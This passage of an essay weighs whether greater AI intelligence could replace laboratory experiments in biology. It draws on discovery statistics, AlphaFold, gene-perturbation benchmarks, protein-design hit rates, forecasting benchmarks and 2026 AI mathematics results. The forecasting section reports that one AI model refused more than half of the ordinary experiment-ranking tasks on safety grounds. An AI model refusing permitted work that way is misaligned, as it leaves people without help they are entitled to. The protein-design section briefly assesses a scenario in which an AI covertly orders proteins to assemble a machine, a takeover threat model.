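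The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) admitted that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others were working on it and failed.

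### How often two people have the same idea

A list of discoveries that more than one person made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out those that only one person made and those that people could have made decades earlier. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that avoid this problem by starting from a whole population of ideas.

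| What the researchers counted | Sample | Share with independent discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research projects | Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures | Nearly all those solved, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine | 3,488 terms, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents | 6.3 million applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The survey figure is an estimate based on the 1.2% of responding scientists who said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubles this share because the average project was presumably half finished. The patent figure counts only formal disputes over who invented something first, so it misses rivals who never applied for a patent.

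Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and each year there is a 2 to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. On this estimate, most ordinary ideas that one person drops stay unpublished for at least 20 years, as Anissimov would expect. Important problems attract more rivals, though, so somebody else should be more likely to publish a major idea.

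To study major ideas, Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, picked 12,564 heavily cited papers that later researchers tended to cite instead of the work those papers had built on. If two of these papers displaced the same earlier paper, they counted as versions of one discovery. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, but their method doesn't establish that the discoverers worked independently. For example, they credit the double helix of DNA independently to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. Another automated search, reported in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), had a related problem. Of the 80 papers the researchers checked, 34 were independent discoveries,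 but 30 came from the same authors spreading their findings over several papers.

Even if scientists were interchangeable, they would miss many ideas. If 1,000 scientists each hit at random on one of 1,000 ideas within reach, on average 264 ideas would have two or more discoverers, 368 would have one, and 368 would have none. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that historical lists of multiples roughly fitted this kind of pattern, called a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues tested Simonton's list, Merton's and two others, and found that a few ideas had far more discoverers than the pattern allows. If some ideas are that much easier to find than others, even more of the hard ones will have no discoverer, for the same average number of discoverers per idea.

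Clancy also describes two periods when politics separated scientists who would normally have read one another's work. During the First World War, the share of citations to enemy countries' papers fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers show that their topics drifted further apart each year. If discoveries simply followed from their preconditions, the two sides should have kept making the same ones separately. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so in this case the Americans had lacked only the ideas.

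### Papers that nobody used for decades

Published work can also go unnoticed. Bibliometricians, who study patterns of citation, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for such papers among 22 million from more than a century of research. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line in between:

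*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that gets no citations until year 50, when it gets 100, scores 2,450.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping ones. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. The most extreme cases often owed their late success to readers in a different field. This is encouraging for thinkism because a superintelligence could read every field. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identified 1,196 pairs of papers that scientists began citing together only after a long delay, much as Swanson had connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease. Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology accounted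 for more of these pairs than any other area.

However, a paper can go uncited without anyone missing a chance to use it. A 1958 recipe for oxidising graphite became famous only after physicists isolated graphene in 2004 and chemists wanted to make it in bulk. A cleverer reader in 1960 would have had little use for the recipe. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, one of Ke and colleagues' top papers, introduced what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables. By their measure the paper lay dormant for over a century, but statisticians had been using the method for decades without citing Pearson.

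The count also can't include neglected papers that have yet to be recognised. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that the longer a paper is deeply neglected, the less likely it is to be recognised later. Some of the papers that are never recognised are presumably useful, but most are probably unimportant.

### More researchers for the same growth

If there were plenty of unused ideas within reach, a larger number of researchers should find more of them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

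growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. In medicine, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

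The OECD explains that the main criticism of Bloom and colleagues is that they measure percentage growth. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If we count transistors added instead, each researcher became more than 100,000 times as productive over that period.

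This criticism doesn't affect the medical figures, which count years of life, but those figures depend heavily on how one measures research effort. Productivity in cancer research halved every 12 years if one measures effort by the number of trials, but only every 116 years by the number of papers. By both measures, productivity had been rising until the mid-1980s.

Newer data on individual US firms give more reason for hope. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had increased. The part of firms' growth that their patents didn't account for had declined. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for smaller advances. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from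 1976 to 2018, measured the effect of research on productivity instead and found that it had risen sharply. The gains now seem to be shorter-lived, because rivals' inventions make them obsolete sooner. The claim that ideas are running out is therefore much less secure than it seemed in 2017.

### Adding millions of AI researchers

Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, falling productivity wouldn't rule out a forecast like Amodei's. If research productivity halves every 13 years, sustaining today's rate of growth for another century would require research effort to reach about 200 times today's level. Fitting that century into a decade means growing ten times as fast, so effort would have to reach about 2,000 times today's level, or more if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation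 Forethought, uses a similar model that allows for duplication and estimates that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold. In its conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

"Research effort" in the historical data means money, which paid for laboratories, animals and trials as well as for people. Increasing that kind of effort 600-fold would also mean far more experiments, whereas adding a million AI researchers increases only the thinking. Forethought's researchers allow for this by assuming that the world would need another ten times as much thinking. The tenfold figure is a guess, and Amdahl's law still limits how much any research that involves waiting can speed up. They also point out that mathematics, computer science and other fast fields could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood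 still, which may be true, but that progress wouldn't include a treatment for ageing.

It also matters why productivity fell, if it did. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were filing their first patent at an older age and that research teams had grown. He argued that people now have to learn more before they can add anything new. An AI that had already read the whole literature would not have this problem. But if productivity fell because the remaining questions need bigger or longer experiments, wide reading would help much less. The totals don't show how much of the fall is due to each cause.

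### Do new tools drive biology?

Amodei estimates, without giving a count to support it, that about one discovery a year drives most progress in biology. The discoveries he lists are mainly tools, including microscopes, DNA sequencing, CRISPR, a method of making neurons fire by shining light on them, mRNA vaccines and engineered immune cells. Only the last entry on his list is for ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

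Nobel Prizes provide a crude check on Amodei's claim. Of the ten chemistry prizes from 2014 to 2023, at least four rewarded methods that biologists use as tools: super-resolution microscopy, cryo-electron microscopy, directed evolution and CRISPR. Of the ten prizes in physiology or medicine, only the one for mRNA vaccines and perhaps the one for sequencing ancient DNA fit Amodei's description. Tools account for about a quarter of the 20 prizes. This share understates their importance, because a prize for a microscope counts only once, however many later discoveries depend on it. Amodei's "more than half" could be right, but the prizes don't establish it.

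If tools do drive biology, Kelly is right that better understanding usually has to wait for better measurements. But somebody has to invent the tools, and researchers can sometimes check in an afternoon whether a new microscope gives a sharper picture, while testing an ageing treatment takes years. Extra intelligence might therefore produce new tools sooner than new treatments. Some tools could have been built earlier if someone had thought of them. The ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Other tools depended on earlier data, as CRISPR did on DNA sequences.

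### Was research three to four times faster in wartime?

Anissimov estimates that research sped up by a factor of three to four in wartime. If correct, this would show that research can speed up greatly even when experiments take as long as before. In *Think Twice* he calls the exact factor subjective. He supports it with a list of five technologies but gives no comparable list for the years before the war.

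The number of patents the United States granted on inventions, however, fell from about 42,000 in 1940 to about 26,000 in 1945. This doesn't refute Anissimov's estimate of a factor of three to four, because the government kept thousands of wartime inventions secret and many inventors were busy with military work that they could not patent. A count of patents would also give the atomic bomb no more weight than a minor invention. But the patent figures don't support his estimate either, and it remains an impression.

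In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly recounts the historian Spencer Weart's finding that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, isolated by wartime secrecy, all derived the same formula for nuclear chain reactions. Only two of the teams used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb. The Americans also needed enormous factories to produce the uranium and plutonium. All six teams had done the thinking, so the difference between them was what Kelly calls work.

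### No mind in the data is far above human

All these counts describe human scientists, so none shows what a much greater intelligence would do. Their closest evidence is the difference between ordinary and great scientists. Merton thought a genius was worth a considerable number of lesser scientists, partly because the same great names kept turning up in separate multiples. Simonton found the physicist Lord Kelvin in 30 multiples.

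The same arithmetic becomes unreliable when we extend it to a superintelligence. Suppose an idea has a 2.5% chance each year of reaching publication, so that the average wait is 40 years. A mind that could do 1,000 times as much research as everyone now in that field would publish it in about two weeks. But the historical rate could be 2.5% both in a field that lacks only the idea, where even two weeks may be too long, and in a field where confirming the idea takes a three-year experiment, which makes two weeks impossible.

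## Tests of whether AI can predict biology without the experiment

Blind tests can give some evidence of how many experiments a better mind could skip, which history can't show. In a blind test, a model predicts the result of an experiment without seeing it, and researchers check the prediction against a laboratory measurement. Where such predictions are reliable, researchers can run fewer experiments or none.

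### Protein shapes

In the scenario Kelly quoted, an AI solved protein folding in a few hours. Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but measuring the chain's folded shape, which determines much of what the protein does, can take months or years.

Since 1994, teams that predict protein shapes have competed every two years in a blind assessment called CASP. The organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. They send out only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the teams' models with the measured structures. The main score is

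*GDT* = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the model places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A model that gets 80% within one ångström, 92% within two, 98% within four and all of them within eight scores 92.5. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and assessors treat anything above about 90 as comparable with an experiment. Its typical error was about one ångström, while the next best team's was nearly three.

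AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 measured protein structures, and from a huge set of protein sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. Pairs that change together across related proteins are therefore probably neighbours. AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

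AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting the structure of most single protein chains that settle into one stable shape. It did not explain how a chain folds, how proteins switch between shapes, or the role of the many floppy stretches that have no stable shape. It was poor at predicting how one mutation alters a shape. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules.

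AlphaFold, a system far short of superintelligence, learned to predict protein structures from existing data, without ordering any new experiments. Kelly's claim that nobody could do this for ageing would therefore have been wrong about protein folding. AlphaFold may not have needed most of the archive either. Researchers who rebuilt it as an open program, OpenFold, trained one version on only 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the full set, and it was nearly as accurate as a version trained on all of them. The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures in about 1999, so a much better thinker might have solved the problem 20 years earlier, although there were far fewer sequences to compare then. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can greatly reduce the data needed.

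But every structure in the archive came from an experiment, and the earliest each took years. Besides predicting shapes, the AI in the scenario also had to invent proteins that would assemble themselves into a machine.

### What a cell does when a gene changes

Ageing happens in cells and tissues, where a prediction has to cover thousands of interacting molecules. Biologists test models of cells by using CRISPR to turn a gene up or down and measuring the activity of all the other genes. McCarty's virtual cell would have to predict those measurements.

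In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five of the seven were foundation models, which first learn general patterns from a large dataset, here the gene activity of up to millions of cells. The first test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were given the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half.

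The rule to beat was addition. On a logarithmic scale, it predicts the activity of each gene as

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 when gene A is turned up and 7 when gene B is turned up, the addition rule predicts 8 for both together. To measure error, the researchers squared the difference between predicted and measured activity for each of the 1,000 most active genes, then took the square root of the sum. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the addition rule, even though the rule used no data from cells with two genes turned up together.

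Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict a surprise, such as an activity of 9.5 where the sum is 8. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such surprises among 124,000 readings, about 4%. Deep models could have improved on addition by finding these, but none did better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. They hardly ever predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

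The researchers then tested whether the models could predict the effects of turning down genes whose alteration was not in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a rule that predicts the average result of the training experiments for every gene. The best predictor was a simple linear model pretrained on gene-altering experiments in a different kind of cell. Pretraining on atlases of undisturbed cells helped very little. Even very large amounts of data from observing cells were a poor substitute for CRISPR data, which come from intervening in them.

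The success of addition also counts in favour of reasoning. After 100 single-gene experiments, a biologist can predict the results for all 4,950 possible pairs fairly well by adding the effects by hand. But interactions between genes matter a great deal in disease, and nobody could predict them.

The study used only four datasets, all from cells that grow indefinitely in the laboratory, and its models are now old. Other teams found much the same at the time. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also beat the leading deep models with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* (2025) extended the comparison to ten datasets and found that the average of all altered cells predicted about as well as the established methods. An average can do well because many alterations harm cells in similar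 ways, for example by slowing their division, so a model can score respectably by learning what harmed cells have in common.

### The measure decides who wins

More recent studies disagree about whether deep models have overtaken simple ones, and much of the disagreement is about how to keep score.

Suppose five genes have activities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in an untreated cell, and 2.5, 4, 5.5, 8 and 10 after an experiment. A model that predicts no change gets a correlation of 0.99 with the measured result, because most genes stay about as active as they were. But it misses both changes, which the experiment was meant to find. *The Delta Gap* (2026) argues that overall correlation makes the task look far easier than it is. In its comparison, a trivial linear model beat all the deep-learning models when only the changes were scored.

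*The Delta Gap* also estimated how much of the answer the existing data contain. One way to predict the effect of altering a new gene is to find the most similar experiment already done and copy its result. This method scored 0.211, where 1 is perfect, when a model chose which experiments to copy, and 0.592 when the researchers chose them using the true answer, which would not be available in a real prediction. A more intelligent system could therefore score up to 2.8 times as high with the same data by choosing better experiments, but copying would still leave a large part of each result unexplained. A more sophisticated method might do better.

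The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with a 2025 contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge. Its scientists turned down 300 genes in human stem cells. They published the results for 150 of them, used 50 for a running scoreboard and kept 100 for the final test. They scored entries on how well they identified which genes changed, how well they told one experiment from another, and their average error.

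The second measure is whether a prediction is closer to the real result of its own experiment than to the results of other experiments. Suppose altering gene A changes two readings by 4 and 0, and altering gene B changes them by 0 and 1. A model makes a cautious prediction of 1 and 0 for gene A. The differences add up to 3 from A's result but only 2 from B's, so the model fails. If its prediction is multiplied by ten, to 10 and 0, the total is 6 from A's result and 11 from B's, so it passes, although its error has doubled. The contest's third measure was meant to penalise exaggerated predictions, but scores worse than the baseline counted as zero, which limited the penalty.

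Measuring how well a model tells experiments apart can also reveal an ability that average error hides. *STRAND* (2026) describes a deep model that takes the DNA around the altered gene as input. It scored between 7.11 and 7.23 on this measure, where chance is 5, while a linear model stayed at chance in every cell type. Addition and averaging reduce error by keeping predictions general, but a drug developer choosing between two genes needs specific ones.

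Other results are mixed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a deep model that beats several simple baselines. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that its calibration method did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. In *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), a linear method called COMPASS performed best on cell types not seen in training, ahead of three deep models, including the Arc Institute's State. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is unresolved and that the choice of metric should depend on how the predictions will be used.

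To treat ageing, researchers would mostly need to work backwards, from the state they want a cell to be in to the change that would produce it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* cites a benchmark in which models built to predict the effects of such changes did little better than chance at naming the gene responsible, at least in unfamiliar cells. Models have still had individual successes. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, describes how the foundation model Geneformer simulated deleting genes one by one and identified possible targets for treating a heart muscle disease, which experiments then supported. A model with a poor average score can therefore still help researchers draw up a shortlist of targets.

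### Designing proteins that bind

Protein design is the folding problem in reverse. Researchers choose a job and look for a protein chain that will do it. The job is usually binding to a particular target molecule, which is how many medicines work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding to all five targets tested. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. In a second experiment, the AI rewrote the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions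 (70%) bound. This rate is much higher, but the original fragments already worked.

Other systems have done better on other targets. Vonk's *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude chose and ran existing design programs by itself. Two outside companies found that 354 of its 1,320 designs bound, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports hit rates of 36% to 88% for small binding proteins designed with specialised models from Biohub, a research organisation.

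If each design has the same chance *p* of binding, a laboratory needs 1/*p* tests on average to find the first success. To have a 95% chance of at least one, it needs *n* tests, where

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Hit rate | Average tests to the first binder | Tests for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (roughly what designers managed before deep learning) | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 9 | 27 |
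| 26.8% (Claude with specialised programs) | 4 | 10 |
| 36% (Biohub, lowest) | 3 | 7 |
| 88% (Biohub, highest) | 1 | 2 |

The table shows that prediction has cut the number of tests for this task by a factor of 100 or more. This is close to what Anissimov hoped for when he imagined learning from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand. The table doesn't rank the systems, because their targets differed.

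An average success rate hides large differences between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 successes were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, a 95% chance of at least one success would take ten designs for IL-17A but about 190 for TrkA, and nobody knows in advance which kind of target they have.

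As with pooling compounds, the saving in calendar time is smaller, because a laboratory can make and test hundreds of small proteins at once. Better prediction saves time mainly when it avoids a second round of tests.

These rates also matter for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders different proteins by post and they must all work together the first time. If a device needs three newly designed parts and each works 10.9% of the time, one copy of each gives a working device about once in 800 attempts. At 88%, even a device with ten parts would work 28% of the time. The AI could order 27 versions of every part to be fairly sure of having a good one, but it would need to test them to find out which worked, and the scenario has no tests. The rates are also for binding, which is simpler than building a machine. A superintelligence might achieve far higher rates than any system today, and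 the rise from 0.1% to 88% within a few years makes that easier to believe than it was in 2008.

A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. It must also avoid affecting other molecules, survive in the body, reach the right tissue, avoid provoking the immune system, and change what the target does. AI can help with some of these requirements too. Rosetta Commons reports that Biohub's binders for PD-L1, a molecule that some tumours use to switch off immune cells, restored the cells' signalling in laboratory tests.

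For ageing, choosing the right target is harder than designing a molecule to bind it, and more designs can't help if the target is wrong. Existing antibodies that block IL-17A work very well against the skin disease psoriasis. But in a trial in Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, one such antibody didn't help and caused more side effects than a placebo, even though researchers had good reasons to expect it to work. If an AI had designed 1,000 perfect binders for IL-17A, all of them would presumably have failed in Crohn's disease too.

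### Forecasting the results of experiments

Each protein model handles one kind of question, but a language model can in principle predict the outcome of any experiment from its description, which is much closer to what a superintelligent scientist would do.

AI models outscored neuroscientists on BrainBench, an early test of predicting experimental results. Both groups had to pick the genuine summary of a neuroscience paper over a version with altered results. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the models scored 81% and the neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would get 50%. But the models only had to recognise the right result, whereas a real forecaster doesn't have two finished answers to compare. They may also have been helped by the genuine version reading more like a published paper.

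*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of 405 questions, half of them in biology, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. Models could not search the web for the answers. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20%. These scores are weaker than they look, because 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, and guessing those while leaving the rest blank would score 10% to 13% overall. One of the models, GPT-5.2, may have seen some of the papers in training, since OpenAI says its training data run to August 2025, but with scores this low, leaks can't have helped much.

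The experts' one large advantage over the models was in judging which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Experts got about 5% right on questions they rated as impossible to predict, and about 80% on those they rated as most predictable. The models' ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy. If all the questions had fallen into those two expert-rated groups, about a fifth would have been in the predictable one. Forecasts that are usually wrong can still save a laboratory time if it knows which ones to trust. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at rating their own predictions.

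By late 2026, researchers could give the AI much more help. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours, a powerful graphics processor and web access. Each agent had to rank a list of experiments by their measured result, for example which versions of an antibody would bind best. Of the 116 tasks, 100 came from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments. To prevent leaks, the researchers removed identifying details from the tasks, kept the answers on a separate system, monitored the agents' searches and told them to stop if they came across the source. The unpublished tasks were the best safeguard, because the agents had no way to look up the answers.

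The score is a rank correlation, which for *n* experiments without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted and true position. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0. If the true order is A, B, C, D, E, the answer C, B, A, E, D scores 0.5. That is slightly better than the best average on the published tasks, 0.478 for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused more than half of them on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 and scored up to 0.431. On the unpublished tasks, twelve of the thirteen systems did better than chance, so the ability to predict is real.

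An AI whose rankings score about 0.45 is also useful to a laboratory. If it ranks 16 candidates and its errors follow a bell curve, the best candidate will be in its top half roughly four times in five. The laboratory could test only that half, with about a one-in-five risk of missing the best candidate. The tasks probably understate what AI can do for an ordinary laboratory, because the researchers avoided simple trends and chose many of the published tasks for their difficulty. They judged difficulty mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did on the tasks.

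Tu and colleagues also found that more thinking time did not help GPT-6 Astra, which did no better at its highest setting even though it took nearly five times as long. More capable models, however, clearly outperformed less capable ones, with average scores ranging from 0.227 to 0.478. The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Because the agents shared the same plausible assumptions, a majority vote would not remove the error.

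The agents' performance depended mostly on what they had to predict. In one set of unpublished tasks about liquids for batteries, all thirteen systems ranked the liquids almost perfectly by how well they conduct electricity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When asked about the range of voltages that the same kind of liquids can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07, no better than guessing.

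### Data of the right kind

In 2025 the computational biologist Claus Wilke wrote an essay titled *We still can't predict much of anything in biology*. That is a fair description of our ability to predict what happens when somebody alters a cell, but it is too sweeping for the shapes of proteins and, increasingly, for binding.

*Why can we predict biology?*, from Turbine, a company that builds computer models of cells, is more hopeful. It argues that cells are predictable because evolution has kept the few arrangements of atoms that work, and a model can learn the pattern they follow. Work on proteins supports this. Biohub trained a protein model on about 2.8 billion natural sequences. *AI for Biologists* describes how such models learn to sort amino acids by electric charge and by whether they repel water, without being given either property. They can also predict which mutations a protein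 will tolerate. Each surviving sequence has in effect passed a trial in some organism's ancestors, so the models can learn from billions of natural experiments.

The data in the Protein Data Bank are also uniform, and they record the positions of atoms, which AlphaFold has to predict. Measurements of what proteins do are much scarcer, and each laboratory makes them in its own way. Erika DeBenedictis, who founded an initiative to collect such measurements, co-wrote an essay saying that about a dozen datasets linking sequence to function had more than 5,000 entries each, and that all of them together would not be nearly enough for even a rough general model. Experiments on cells have a further difficulty, because the effect of altering a gene depends on the type of cell, its surroundings and the other genes. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, and the leukaemia study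 measured 124 of them.

Ageing is unlike the problems where these predictions succeeded. Biologists have plenty of data on how old cells differ from young ones, but these data are observational, the kind that helped least in predicting the effects of altering genes. Turbine's argument from evolution is also weaker here. Natural selection acts strongly on whether a protein folds but only weakly on what happens to a body after it reproduces, so there is less reason to expect old bodies to follow a tidy pattern. Natural selection has also never acted on most of the drugs that people might invent. An AI may soon be able to design a molecule that binds well to almost any target a researcher names, but still be unable to predict whether hitting that target would make anybody live longer.

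To train an AlphaFold for ageing, researchers would need a large archive of treatments with measured effects on lifespan. Nobody knows how large. If it needed 10,000 treatments, matching the number of protein chains that were nearly enough to train OpenFold, and each treatment were tested on 50 mice, it would require half a million mice. Laboratories already use many millions a year. All the treatments could be tested at the same time, so the archive would be ready in three or four years, about as long as a mouse can live. A model trained on it would predict lifespan in mice. Building the same archive for people would take decades, however many volunteers there were.

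## What AI systems have discovered with and without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't need an archive of that kind. The definitions and axioms they start from already determine whether a theorem is true, so they need a proof rather than new measurements. Mathematics is therefore where reasoning alone should be most likely to solve hard problems, and in 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of them this way.

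### Open problems that needed only a proof

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, released manuscripts with results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

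One result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2, but before October nobody had ruled them out of any band of constant width. The model's 199-page proof ruled them out above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, together a quarter of the strip. In November AI helped to prove the full hypothesis.

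Leech and colleagues note that the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If so, number theorists already had both methods. This is evidence against the view, drawn from Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries, that few good ideas go unused once their preconditions are met.

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that a wave can focus very intensely but only for a moment. 凤凰网's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) explains that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that the models proved the conjecture in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a shape can be if a needle inside it can point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the three-dimensional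 case only in 2025.

At the same time, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether any combination of *n* yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2*ⁿ* attempts, and the hypothesis says that cleverer methods can slow this exponential growth but never escape it. Computer scientists had believed it for nearly 30 years, and hundreds of papers assumed it, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The hypothesis is false, and disproving it required no new observations.

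On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 by 20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 5,000 steps, but the best known general method for the permanent takes more than 20 million. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

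In September OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. It took about a week. But Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on closely related problems, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of its approach from that work and then rushed to pursue it. If it had, some of the human thinking that led to the answer took place before that week.

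### What the proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes a proof as a chain of small steps. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps in the proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write them as 2*m* and 2*n* and derive 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel would reject 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + 2*n*).

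Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. For the 199-page paper on the zeta function, Leech and colleagues found that the statement was nine lines long and used the standard definition of the function, which left little room for trickery.

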